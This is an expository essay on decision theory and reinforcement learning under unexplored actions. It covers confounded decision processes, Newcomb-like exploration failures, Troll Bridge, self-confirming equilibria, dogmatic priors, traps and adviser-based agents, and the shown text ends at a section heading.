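A randomised trial would solve the hospital's problem, because a coin toss doesn't depend on severity. But it also makes no use of what the doctors knew. Suppose the treatment instead lowered mild patients' recovery from 80% to 60%. A trial would then find that 45% recover with or without treatment, which would suggest that the choice doesn't matter. If the doctors decided, 53% would recover, because they mostly treat the patients whom the treatment helps.

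*Markov Decision Processes with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2016) studies this loss of information. In its main example, a doctor's choices depend on a patient's mood and wealth, which nobody records. The doctor is always inclined toward the worse option. Following that inclination leaves the patient healthy 10–30% of the time, while doing the opposite succeeds 70–90% of the time. Averaged over mood and wealth, however, giving the drug and withholding it have the same immediate effect. Standard learning algorithms that were free to experiment did no better than choosing at random.

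Zhang and Bareinboim's remedy is to interrupt the decision just before the doctor acts, record the intended action and add it to the state. A policy can then respond to the intention, for example by doing the opposite. They prove that the best policy of this kind is never worse than the best ordinary policy, and that the two are equally good if there are no hidden causes. The usual equations for values still hold, so existing algorithms need no other change. In one simulation, an algorithm given the intended action earned a total reward of about 20,300, compared with 13,300 without it.

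An old dataset can't show what would happen if a doctor acted against their intention. In ordinary records, the doctor always did what they intended, so once the intention is part of the state, every other action is unsupported. Zhang and Bareinboim use old records to estimate the results of following an intention, but they need new experiments to estimate the results of overriding it.

Bareinboim and colleagues describe a casino that deliberately exploits its players' inclinations. It uses cameras on its slot machines to judge whether a player is drunk, and it lowers the payout on the machine that the player is likely to prefer. Each machine pays out 15% of the time to players who choose for themselves. When inspectors assign players to machines at random, each pays out 30% of the time, which is the legal minimum. Both figures are accurate, but neither shows that players would do best by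 noticing which machine they are inclined to choose and playing the other, which would win 45% of the time.

### A predictor that cannot foresee exploration

Garrabrant describes a similar difficulty for the exploring agent that chooses between $5 and $10, using a variant of Newcomb's problem. In the original problem, a predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it expects you to leave a smaller, visible prize behind. In his version, the agent keeps the bill it takes and also receives a much larger reward if the predictor expects it to take the $5. The predictor knows exactly what the agent knows.

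Suppose the extra reward is $100 times the predicted probability of taking the five, and the agent explores in about 1% of rounds:

| Agent's habit | Predicted probability of taking the five | Total if it takes the five | Total if it takes the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always the five | 0.99 | $104 | $109 |
| Almost always the ten | 0.01 | $6 | $11 |

The agent can't tell in advance when it will explore, so neither can the predictor, and the prediction is the same whichever bill the agent takes when it explores. The ten therefore always looks $5 better. The agent learns to take it, the predictor comes to expect that, and the agent ends up with about $11 a round instead of $104. Exploration had to be unpredictable to bankrupt the misleading trader in the ordinary 5-and-10 problem, but here that unpredictability breaks the link between the action and the prediction.

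The same thing happens in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar ability that tries to imitate the agent. If the agent starts by cooperating, its random defections earn high rewards because the opponent doesn't expect them. The agent then learns to defect, and the opponent gradually learns to expect this. A predictor powerful enough to foresee exploration would solve this problem, because taking the five at random would then earn the large reward.

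Whether the agent makes a mistake depends on the decision theory. A defender of CDT would say the choice can't change a prediction already made, so taking the ten always adds $5. But this agent follows EDT, which should favour the five because taking it is normally evidence of a favourable prediction. Its experiments have removed that evidence, so it ranks the options as CDT does.

### Policies that are optimal given themselves

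Self-driving cars could face the same problem. A manufacturer might test careful and aggressive driving by choosing one at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using, so they treat it the same way on both kinds of day, and the careful days look better. But once many careful cars are on the road, other drivers learn they can cut in front of them. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to introduce decision processes in which rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as its action.

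They study *value-based* learners, which estimate a value for each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Let *q*_π(*a*) be the true value of action *a* while the agent follows policy π. In a problem with one state, a policy is *strongly ratifiable* if

$$\pi(a)>0\ \Longrightarrow\ q_\pi(a)=\max_{a'}q_\pi(a')$$

Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner settles on a policy, that policy must be strongly ratifiable, meaning that every action it takes is a best action given that the agent follows that policy. They assume that the learner's probability of taking the action it rates highest approaches 1, and that its estimates become accurate for any policy it settles on. The second assumption usually requires the learner to keep exploring. If some other action were better under the final policy, exploration would eventually reveal this and the learner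 would switch, contradicting the premise that it had settled.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, let *p* be the probability that the agent takes only the closed box. That choice is worth 10*p* on average, and taking both boxes is worth 5 + 10*p*. Taking both is therefore better by 5 at every *p*, so the only ratifiable policy is to take both every time. But the policy's own average reward is

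$$p\cdot 10p+(1-p)(5+10p)=5+5p$$

which is highest at *p* = 1. The learner can settle only on the policy that earns 5, although another earns 10.

A learner that stops exploring has to meet only a weaker condition, that the actions it still takes are equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, including always taking only the closed box. The learner could therefore keep that better policy, but in the ordinary 5-and-10 problem it could also keep taking the five.

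Ratifiable policies can also differ in quality. Suppose the agent plays with someone who follows the same policy. Each gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 if they differ. If both have settled on B, an agent that explores A almost always gets 0, but adopting A as a policy would double its reward. Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, but a learner may never reach one. In a version of Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also the best policy. An epsilon-exploring learner can't settle on it, because it nearly always takes whichever action has the higher estimated value.

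An agent can instead assign values to whole policies. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that does this. In a Newcomb problem with prizes of 1 and 10, it took only the closed box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55, which is the best policy. But the researchers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. A learner without that information would have to keep each policy long enough for the predictor to respond.

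### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge* is a decision problem in which a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it for a bad reason. *Musings on Exploration* gives a version for exploring agents. The agent gets 0.5 for staying put and 1 for crossing, but if it crosses as an exploration step, the troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets 0.

An agent that starts by valuing crossing at 0.4 crosses only when it explores. The bridge collapses each time it does, so its estimate falls towards zero and it never learns that crossing by choice is safe. An agent that starts at 0.6 crosses by choice, receives a reward of 1 and keeps crossing.

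Abram Demski's essay *Troll Bridge* presents a proof-based version and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying is worth 0, and being on the bridge when it explodes is worth −10. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard formal system for reasoning about whole numbers, is inconsistent. The agent takes the action for which it can prove the highest utility in PA.

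Let S be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The agent can reason as follows within PA:

1. Suppose PA proves S.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. Given its program, the agent crosses only if PA has proved that crossing gives 10 or 0.
4. PA has then proved two different utilities for an action the agent takes, so PA is inconsistent.
5. The troll therefore destroys the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
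6. Steps 2 to 5 show that S is true if PA proves S. By Löb's theorem, which also led the proof-searching agent to take the five, PA proves S.

The agent now has a proof that crossing gives −10, so it stays. If PA is consistent, as mathematicians generally believe, the troll would have let it cross safely.

*Troll Bridge* accepts that refusing to cross is reasonable for an agent that acts only on proofs, because the agent can't prove that its own logic is consistent. It objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode, and gives a second version of the problem in which that certainty leads to a clear mistake. In this version, the agent uses probabilities and maximises expected utility, but a form of the chicken rule makes it cross if its probability of crossing is exactly zero. The troll destroys the bridge only if that rule made the agent cross.

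Suppose the agent can prove that crossing gives −10. It would then never cross to gain utility, so if it crosses, the chicken rule must be the reason, and the troll destroys the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing gives −10 without the initial assumption. An agent that gave this outcome a probability of 1% would expect 9.8 from crossing, but this agent is certain of it and would refuse to cross even if the explosion lowered its utility by only 0.000001.

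According to *Troll Bridge*, an exploring agent based on logical induction might cross successfully for a long time, receiving 10 each time, and still stop crossing once it finds the proof.

### Unfair test or faulty reasoning?

*Musings on Exploration* argues that the exploration version is unfair because the troll punishes randomised trials, which are among the best ways to learn what causes what. A similar troll could defeat almost any algorithm for slot-machine problems. For example, if an algorithm gives unfamiliar options a bonus for the information they would provide, the troll can destroy the bridge whenever the bonus is large. The post initially exempts Thompson sampling, which draws a model at random from the agent's beliefs and takes the best action under that model. After a commenter objected, the author accepted that a troll could defeat it too, by punishing any crossing that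 the agent's overall beliefs don't rank highest.

Demski agrees about this version. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he proposes two tests for whether a version reveals a real fault in the agent. The agent must fail whatever its initial beliefs, and it must have a way to succeed. The exploration version doesn't meet the first test, because an agent that starts out optimistic gets across. If the troll also punished anyone who crossed without a record of earlier successes, no agent could succeed, so that version wouldn't meet the second test. The probabilistic proof version meets both, since the agent refuses to cross whatever its initial beliefs about its own consistency, but would be safe if it crossed because it expected to gain.

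Demski blames the method of evaluating an action by adding "I take this action" to everything the agent knows and working out what follows. EDT does this with probabilities and proof-based agents with axioms. In a discussion of *Troll Bridge*, he compares this reasoning to that of a chess player who sees that moving the queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only bad players endanger their queens and that a bad player would bungle the checkmate, and so rejects a winning move.

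One commenter replies that the proof-based agent's reasoning is sound. It would cross only after proving something a consistent system can't prove, so crossing would mean its logic was inconsistent. Demski partly accepts this for the proof-based agent, but not for the probabilistic one, which could treat crossing as a calculated risk. Another commenter thinks the inference is right for an observer who knows the agent's program and sees it start to cross, but wrong for the agent while it is deciding. This distinction explains how a valid proof can still be a bad basis for a choice.

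Demski proposes storing the agent's expectation for each action separately instead of calculating it from conditional probabilities. He argues that the stored and calculated expectations should agree in real situations, because an agent for which they differ will accept a set of bets that loses money overall. But they may differ inside a hypothetical. Under the supposition that PA proves S, the agent could still expect 10 from crossing and cross for that reason. The troll would leave the bridge alone, so the proof would fail at the step that attributes the crossing to the chicken rule. Demski's diagnosis is more convincing than his solution, because he hasn't yet constructed an agent that works this way.

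### Checking whether the reason matters

In practice, we need evidence that an action's outcome doesn't depend on why the agent took it. The most direct test is to compare the results of choosing an action with the results of taking it at random in the same situation. In the original hospital, 36% of the patients whom doctors choose to treat recover, compared with 60% of those treated in a randomised trial. This gap shows that a hidden cause affects both the doctors' choices and recovery. Equal recovery rates would be weaker evidence that there is no hidden cause, because opposite effects can cancel out in an average.

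An agent can make the same comparison by recording whether each action was exploratory. Against the troll that punishes exploration, it would find that exploratory crossings earn 0 and deliberate ones earn 1, but only if it sometimes crosses deliberately. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* describes a predictor that makes this harder by rewarding the agent for taking only the closed box as an experiment, but not for doing so to get the reward. An agent that suspects this learns nothing from experimenting with single actions, because it already expects those experiments to succeed.

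To test the policy instead of the single action, the agent would have to actually follow the policy for a while and see whether the reward continued. A car manufacturer could similarly randomly assign some cities careful cars and others aggressive ones, and keep them there until local drivers had adjusted.

If nobody has ever taken an action, there are no deliberate or random uses to compare, so the evidence has to come from knowledge of how the outcome arises. An ordinary slot machine cannot detect why someone pulled its arm, so random pulls would show what deliberate ones would pay. The casino's machines have cameras, so the same inference would be unsafe for them.

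## Can a false belief about an untried action last?

An agent can hold a false belief about an untried action forever, even if it updates correctly on everything it sees. Suppose a safe action pays 0.5 at every step. The agent gives a probability of 0.6 to the hypothesis that deviating even once would end all reward, and 0.4 to the hypothesis that the other action pays 1 at every step. It therefore expects deviating to earn 0.4 per step, so it stays with the safe action. Under both hypotheses, the safe action pays 0.5, so seeing that payout never changes the agent's probabilities.

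After a million steps, the agent still gives the trap a probability of 0.6. If there is no trap, it has missed half the reward it could have earned.

The belief lasts because the feared loss is permanent. If a bad result made the agent lose only one step's reward, trying the other action would be worthwhile even with only two steps left.

### Giving up on the better arm

Even an agent that experiments may stop too soon. The economist Michael Rothschild proved in 1974 that a shop experimenting optimally with two prices can settle forever on the less profitable one.

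A slot machine with two arms shows how a false belief can last. One arm always pays 0.5. The other pays either 1 or 0, and it is equally likely to be good, paying 1 on 75% of pulls, or bad, paying 1 on 25%. The agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. Each payout from the uncertain arm triples the odds that it is good, and each failure divides them by three. The best plan is to keep pulling this arm until failures outnumber payouts by two. The probability that the arm is good has then fallen to 0.1, and what the agent might still learn no longer makes up for the arm's lower expected payout.

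If the arm is good, the agent still gives up on it with probability (1/3)², or 1 in 9. It then always takes the guaranteed 0.5, so its estimate stays at 0.1. A more patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.99, gives up only when failures outnumber successes by four, which still happens with a good arm 1 time in 81.

### Self-confirming beliefs

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) describes the same kind of resting point in games. In a self-confirming equilibrium, as in a Nash equilibrium, each player makes the best choice given their beliefs. But the beliefs need to be correct only about moves that occur, so no player sees anything that contradicts them. A one-player case is an agent that always takes the five-dollar bill because it expects to get nothing from taking the ten.

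*Superstition and Rational Learning* (2003) examines which false beliefs can survive among patient, rational learners. Its example is a law in the Code of Hammurabi that makes an accused man jump into a river. If he drowns, his accuser takes his house, and if he survives, the accuser is put to death. The law relies on the belief that the river drowns the guilty and spares the innocent. If a ruler could make people believe this, he could apparently also convince them that lightning strikes criminals, and then he would not need judges or witnesses.

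The lightning belief would not last. Young people with long lives ahead of them would commit a few crimes to see what happened, and would find that lightning strikes honest people just as often. (The model treats punishment as a fixed cost, after which life goes on. People who expected the lightning to kill them would be in the same position as the agent that fears a trap.)

The belief that the innocent always survive the river can last because only accusers can test it, and they rarely get the chance. Suppose anyone punished loses 10, a crime or a false accusation brings a gain of 1, and the river drowns half of those who jump in, guilty or not. Anyone who witnesses a crime must accuse somebody. An accuser who names the criminal loses 5 on average, because the accuser is punished if the criminal survives. Naming an innocent person would mean an average loss of only 4, but an accuser who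 thinks the innocent always survive expects to lose 9. Accusers therefore tell the truth, criminals lose 4 on average, and hardly anyone commits a crime. Crimes are so rare that an accuser who experimented would wait a long time to use the result, so even a patient accuser doesn't try.

More generally, patient learners find out what follows directly from their own deviations, but they can keep false beliefs about moves further from normal play. In another of the paper's examples, three people move in turn, and each can pass or stop. Stopping gives that person 1 and the others nothing. If all three pass, each gets 2. The third person would pass, but the second wrongly expects the third to stop and so plans to stop first. The first person knows this and stops immediately. The second person therefore hardly ever gets to move, so the mistake persists and everyone gets less than 2. Subgame perfection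 would allow only the outcome in which all three pass.

A belief that overrates an untried action is easier to correct than one that underrates it. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, compare the two errors in economic policy. A government that overrates a new policy adopts it and sees the results. If it underrates the policy, it keeps the old one and gets no evidence against its belief, so it may never correct the error without enough experimentation.

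### Why aversion to ambiguity protects familiar actions

*Ambiguity* is uncertainty about the odds themselves. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2015) proves that the set of self-confirming equilibria grows or stays unchanged as players become more averse to ambiguity.

In a version of their main example, a player can take a sure payment of 1.1 or play one of two guessing games against opponents drawn from a large population. In both games, the player guesses whether the opponent has chosen heads or tails. In the low-stakes game, a right guess pays 2 and a wrong one pays 1. In the high-stakes game, a right guess pays 4 and a wrong one pays 0. If half the opponents choose heads, the low-stakes game pays 1.5 on average and the high-stakes game pays 2.

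A player who keeps choosing one game learns its average payment but learns nothing about the other. Suppose the player thinks that the opponents in an untried game either all choose heads or all choose tails, with equal probability. If *x* and *y* are the payments for a right and a wrong guess, the player values the untried game at

$$V=\phi^{-1}\Bigl(\tfrac12\,\phi(x)+\tfrac12\,\phi(y)\Bigr),\qquad \phi(u)=-e^{-\alpha u}$$

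where α measures aversion to ambiguity. As α approaches zero, *V* approaches the ordinary average. As α grows without limit, *V* falls to the lower payment, which is the worst-case rule.

| Aversion to ambiguity | Value of untried low-stakes game | Value of untried high-stakes game | What the player may choose forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 2.00 | High-stakes game |
| α = 1 | 1.38 | 0.67 | Either game |
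| Worst case only | 1.00 | 0.00 | Either game or the sure payment |

With α = 1, someone used to the low-stakes game knows that it is worth 1.5 and values the other at only 0.67, so they stay. The general proof uses the same comparison. The player has learned from experience what the familiar action yields, without ambiguity, so its value doesn't depend on α, while the value of every alternative stays the same or falls as α rises. A belief that keeps one player from switching will therefore also stop a more ambiguity-averse player from switching.

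The worst-case rule allows the largest set of stable outcomes, so an agent that uses it can avoid an untried arm forever, even when given repeated chances to choose that arm.

The theorem has three conditions. First, players must see their own payoffs, since otherwise even the familiar action stays ambiguous. Second, what they learn must depend on what they do. If everyone could see the results of every option, only Nash equilibria would remain. Third, players must not be able to commit to a random choice. A player who could commit to guessing by coin toss would average 2 in the high-stakes game whatever the opponents did, and aversion to ambiguity would not affect which outcomes could last.

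Players in this model also care only about the current round, so they ignore what they could learn from a trial. Battigalli and colleagues conjecture that if players did experiment, the more averse ones would stop sooner.

### A universal agent that never deviates

An agent can have these problems even if it considers many hypotheses. AIXI considers every computable environment and gives each a positive prior probability, but Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it can have the same problem as the agent that fears a trap.

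They start with any such prior, which yields an average environment ξ, and any computable policy π. They then define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, and gives a reward of 0 forever after any deviation. The new prior, which they call *dogmatic*, mixes the two:

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

(The weights may add up to less than 1.) Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the argument has three steps:

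1. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions. The share of belief in ν therefore stays at 1/(1 + ε), whatever happens.
2. A deviation earns nothing if ν is true and at most 1 otherwise, so it is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.
3. As long as the agent expects more than ε from following π, it follows π.

With ε = 0.1, the agent assigns a 91% probability to any deviation being disastrous, and values deviating at no more than 0.091. It will stay with any policy that it expects to yield more than 0.1. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, AIXI could forever follow a policy that gets only a third of the bits right, even though random guessing would get half. It still learns to predict the results of its own policy accurately, so it is wrong only about actions it never takes.

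The threat of later punishment doesn't deter an agent that cares only about the next reward, and such an agent succeeds at the prediction task. In Markov decision processes where every state remains reachable, no mistake is permanent, so the problem also disappears, provided the agent looks further and further ahead.

The dogmatic prior may be contrived. *Musings on Exploration* argues that a hypothesis with a special law punishing one action needs a longer description, which lowers its prior probability. If each extra bit halves that probability, ten extra bits make the hypothesis roughly a thousand times less likely. The punishment must also be undetectable except by taking the action, whereas real dangers usually leave other evidence. For example, people can learn about a nuclear arsenal from small tests.

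But description length depends on the programming language. Leike and Hutter consider accepting only languages that can simulate a standard one with a short program, but the dogmatic language for ε = 0.1 can do this with only four extra bits. Even if the standard language also had to simulate the accepted one with a short program, someone would still have to choose the standard. The complexity argument gives good reason to expect extreme dogmatism to be rare under sensible priors, but it doesn't guarantee that a given agent will avoid it.

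### How much exploration is enough?

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, study what an agent must do to eventually become optimal in every deterministic computable environment. They call an agent *strongly* asymptotically optimal if its shortfall from the best policy tends to zero, and *weakly* asymptotically optimal if its average shortfall over time does. A weakly optimal agent can still make serious mistakes, provided they become ever less frequent.

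They prove that no agent can achieve the strong goal if its discounting is computable. Suppose "up" always pays 0.5 and "down" pays 0. A strongly optimal agent must at some point stop making long runs of "down". A second environment is identical until that point, but afterwards a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for every later "down". The agent never makes such a run, so it sees the same rewards in both environments and earns at most 0.5 in the second, where at least 0.75 is available.

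An agent can achieve the weak goal with ordinary discounting, in which each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before. Lattimore and Hutter's agent normally acts as if it were in the first environment on a fixed list that fits everything it has seen. At step *n*, it has a 1/*n* chance of starting a burst of about log *n* random actions. With natural logarithms, it spends only about 100 of its first million steps exploring. The bursts must keep getting longer because single deviations would never earn a reward that requires many in a row.

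No deterministic program can reach even the weak goal, because a computable environment could predict each of the program's actions and reward only the alternative. If an agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age, no agent at all can reach the goal, because exploring for long enough to matter would take up too much of the agent's life.

AIXI fails to reach the weak goal because in some environments it eventually stops exploring. Leike (2016) proves in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that the expected shortfall of Thompson sampling, by contrast, tends to zero even when outcomes are random. Meulemans and colleagues cite Thompson sampling as a remedy for dogmatic priors. In the example at the start of this section, an agent using Thompson sampling draws the no-trap hypothesis 40% of the time and acts on it, so it soon deviates and learns the truth.

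### Errors that nobody can undo

If the trap is real, however, that agent loses all future reward, and by its own estimate this was the more likely result. This is not a failure under the formal definitions. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent in an inescapable bad state is technically optimal, because no other policy would do better from there. Leike and Hutter make a similar complaint that, to reach weak optimality, BayesExp (a version of AIXI with added exploration) must take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

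Leike's stronger guarantee is that Thompson sampling's average loss per step, compared with the best policy, tends to zero. This holds only in environments where the agent can recover from its mistakes.

Without recovery, no strategy does well in both possible worlds. An agent loses 0.5 per step if it deviates and there is a trap, or if it never deviates and there isn't one. Deciding once by coin toss gives an expected loss of 0.25 per step in either world, and no strategy has a lower worst-case expected loss. More time doesn't help, because the agent learns nothing from the safe action, and its first deviation either traps it permanently or shows that there is no trap.

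A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* adds that what counts as a trap depends on whether we attribute our uncertainty to randomness or to hidden facts. Suppose action A leads to permanent bliss with probability 0.7 and permanent misery with probability 0.3, while B leads to each with probability 0.5. If the outcomes are truly random, A is simply the better choice. If hidden facts determine them, A is a trap in some possible worlds, even though the agent has the same evidence and should still choose A.

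### Asking an adviser

An agent can also get evidence from someone who already knows which actions are safe. Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that hands over some of its choices to an adviser and learns from what happens. Kosoy proves that the agent's average loss compared with the best policy tends to zero as it becomes more patient, even in environments with traps. The proof assumes finitely many hypotheses, states and actions. It also assumes that the adviser always avoids traps and takes the best action with at least some minimum probability. The adviser can therefore make quite poor decisions overall, and the agent can end up performing much better than the adviser.

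Suppose that in the trap example, the adviser takes the untried action 10% of the time if it is safe and never if it isn't. If the adviser takes it once and receives 1, the agent knows that there is no trap. If the adviser avoids it 44 times in a row, the agent's probability of a trap rises from 0.6 to over 0.99. When the action is safe, 44 refusals in a row have only about a 1% chance, so the agent almost certainly learns whether there is a trap without taking the risk itself.

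This works only because the adviser knows something the agent doesn't. An adviser who shares the false belief will also avoid the action every time. An agent that trusts this adviser treats each refusal as evidence for the belief and becomes more than 99% sure of it.

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) combines an adviser, whom they call a mentor, with worst-case choice. Their agent collects models of the world, starting with the most probable, until their total probability passes a threshold β. It then plans for the worst case among those models. If it gives a trap a 5% probability and a single harmless model the other 95%, it ignores the trap at β = 0.9 but takes it into account at β = 0.96.

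"Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proves that, for any δ > 0 the designer chooses, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will avoid causing kinds of events that have never happened before, with probability at least 1 − δ. Nobody has to list the dangerous events in advance, but the agent's models must be varied enough to include ones in which such an event brings disaster. As with the dogmatic prior, no observation can refute such a model until the event occurs, and here the designer relies on that persistence for safety.

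Pessimism alone would leave the agent stuck, so the agent sometimes lets the mentor act. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability of deferring falls to zero. This guarantee is weaker than Kosoy's, which compares the agent with the best possible policy. If the mentor tries the action the agent has been avoiding and nothing bad happens, the agent can learn to use it. If the mentor always takes the safe action, the agent can go on earning 0.5 when 1 is available, and the guarantee still holds because the mentor also earns 0.5.

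## Each rule applied to both kinds of untried action

Suppose an agent has one choice left in each running example and starts out certain that it won't take the untried action. In the unseen-arm problem, it has a log of 4,000 pulls of the first arm. In the 5-and-10 problem, its log shows only choices of the five, so the log is consistent with any payoff for the ten from $0 to $10. The offline methods use only these logs. The other rules can also use a model of the world, which treats every payout rate for the second arm as equally likely and correctly values the ten at $10.

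| Rule | Unseen arm: score; choice | Ten-dollar bill: score; choice | Is the score a belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning without a correction | Starting value or network's guess; either arm | Starting value or network's guess; either bill | No |
| Importance weighting | 0; first arm | $0; five | No |
| Interval of possible values | 0 to 1; undecided | $0 to $10; undecided | A range without probabilities |
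| Behaviour regularisation | Irrelevant; first arm | Irrelevant; five | No |
| Pessimism | 0; first arm | $0; five | No |
| EDT, using the ratio | Undefined; no verdict | Undefined; no verdict | There is no score |
| EDT, with conditional probability as basic | Any value; either arm | Any value; either bill | Yes, but an unconstrained one |
| Bayesian averaging or CDT | 0.5; tie | $10; ten | Yes |
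| Vanishing trembles or conditional oracles | 0.5; tie | $10; ten | Yes |
| Proof search with the chicken rule | No provable payoff; no verdict | $10; ten | Yes, a proved one |
| Epsilon-exploration, over many rounds | True payout rate; better arm | $10; ten | Yes |

Bayesian averaging, CDT, trembles and conditional oracles agree in both problems because they rely on the same model. A different model of the second arm would change all four scores.

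Importance weighting chooses the $5 only because it counts the missing reward for the $10 as zero. If we recorded each payoff as a shortfall from $10, it would choose the $10, but only because zero would then happen to be the correct value.

*RoboFQE* (2026), which uses a learned value function to evaluate robot policies without running them, shows how wrong a network's guesses can be. A policy that moved at random had a true return of zero on every task, but its estimated return ranged from about 0.18 to 0.25 across one group of tasks and from 0.36 to 0.55 across two others. These estimates were as high as those for trained policies, or higher.

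### How caution reproduces the 5-and-10 error

With payoffs between $0 and $10 and *n* records of the five, the lower confidence bounds are

$$\text{five: } 5-10\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}},\qquad \text{ten: } 0$$

From the eighth record onwards, the five has the higher score. Each time the agent takes the five, it adds another record, so the five's score rises towards $5 while the ten's stays at $0. The pessimist therefore acts as if it believed the ten were worthless, although it doesn't hold that belief.

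Regularising the learner towards an agent that always takes the five leads to the same choice. The KL penalty keeps the probability of taking the ten at zero, even if the learner correctly values the ten at $10.

If the agents learn that each bill is worth its face value, the pessimist can discard every model in which the ten pays less, so it raises the ten's score to $10 and takes it. The regularised agent accepts the news and still takes the five. An EDT agent that uses the ratio formula still can't evaluate the ten as long as it is certain it won't take that bill. Correcting the last two agents' choices requires a positive probability for the ten.

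### Trembles supply no missing data

In the unseen-arm problem, let θ be the second arm's payout rate, and let *p*(θ) describe the agent's beliefs about it. If the agent pulls the arm by mistake with probability ε, whatever θ is, then

$$P(\text{paid}\mid\text{pull})=\frac{\varepsilon\int\theta\,p(\theta)\,d\theta}{\varepsilon}=E[\theta]$$

The ε cancels, so every nearby distribution gives the average payout rate the agent already expected. An agent with uniform beliefs gets 0.5, and one that expects a rate of 0.1 gets 0.1. A conditional oracle has the same limitation. It compares the results of a program that represents the whole situation, so whoever writes that program must supply a payout rate for the second arm. The same cancellation solves the 5-and-10 problem because the model there already contains the right payoff.

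Real exploration adds data. A hundred pulls of the second arm would give an estimate of its payout rate with a standard error of at most 0.05. An offline learner can't make those pulls during training, although the Bayesian agent that Ni and colleagues trained can try the arm afterwards.

In a forum discussion of *What is causality to an evidential decision theorist*, commenters considered whether the two kinds of noise are the same. One pointed out that CDT can evaluate actions that "never happen", while EDT can't. Another replied that we could add random noise to the agent's actions and let the noise shrink to zero. The second commenter accepted that it would be a serious obstacle if the answer depended on how we added the noise, but thought that unlikely.

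The same commenter distinguished this noise from epsilon-exploration. EDT uses noise to avoid a division by zero, whereas reinforcement learning uses it to improve the search for a good policy, as in simulated annealing, an optimisation method that makes random moves and gradually reduces them. A reply suggested conditional oracles as a way to avoid the division by zero.

The distinction is correct, but the comparison with annealing leaves out the main benefit of exploration, new evidence. Garrabrant's exploring agent uses noise both to keep the probability of taking the ten above zero and to learn what taking it yields.

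The commenter's guess that the method of adding noise doesn't matter is wrong, however. In Selten's three-player game, the ratio between two players' slips determines what the third believes. The same can happen with one agent and one arm. Suppose the second arm's payout rate is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, and a slip is ten times more likely if the rate is 0.1, perhaps because the same fault affects both the agent and the machine. Then

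$$P(\text{paid}\mid\text{pull})=\frac{1\times0.9+10\times0.1}{1+10}\approx0.17$$

However small the slips become, the answer stays at 0.17 instead of 0.5.

### A betting test for beliefs

Prices for bets can show whether a score represents a belief. Suppose a bystander is about to pull the second arm, so that a bet gives the agent no new reason to pull it. One ticket is worth $1 if the arm pays, and another is worth $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will win, so if the agent's prices are probabilities, they must add up to $1.

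A worst-case agent pays no more for a ticket than its expected value in the least favourable model. For the first ticket, that model has an arm that never pays, and for the second, an arm that always pays. Both prices are therefore zero:

| How the agent sets its prices | Ticket for "pays" | Ticket for "doesn't pay" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian average, uniform prior | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 |
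| Certainty that the arm never pays | $0.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Worst case | $0.00 | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| Importance weighting | $0.00 | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| Q-learning, with estimates starting at 1 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $2.00 |

In the last two rows, the ticket's payment is the reward. An agent that is certain the arm never pays passes the test, so the test distinguishes beliefs from other scores but doesn't show whether a belief is accurate.

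If the data limit the payout rate to between ℓ and *u*, the worst-case prices are ℓ and 1 − *u*. Their total falls short of $1 by *u* − ℓ, the width of the interval. For the first arm, which was pulled 4,000 times, each price is about $0.48 and the shortfall is 4 cents. With enough data, a worst-case agent's prices are almost the same as probabilities.

The worst-case agent can fail the test without being irrational. If it were willing to sell tickets at the same prices, someone could exploit it by taking both for nothing and collecting $1. But the agent would sell a ticket on the second arm only for $1, because in its worst case that ticket wins. However, if both tickets cost 40 cents and the agent judges each one separately, it refuses them and gives up a certain profit of 20 cents. If it judges them together, it buys both.

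The test doesn't work for a zero-probability action when the bet depends on the agent's own choice. Suppose the seller refunds the price unless the agent takes the ten. If *p* is the agent's conditional probability of winning and *c* is the price of a $1 ticket, the expected profit is

$$P(\text{ten})\,(p-c)=0\times(p-c)=0$$

The agent is indifferent at every price, so you can't infer *p* from its bets. An agent that treats conditional probability as basic could be sure that taking the ten would leave it with nothing, and nobody could discover this by offering it bets.

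### Choosing actions by assuming success

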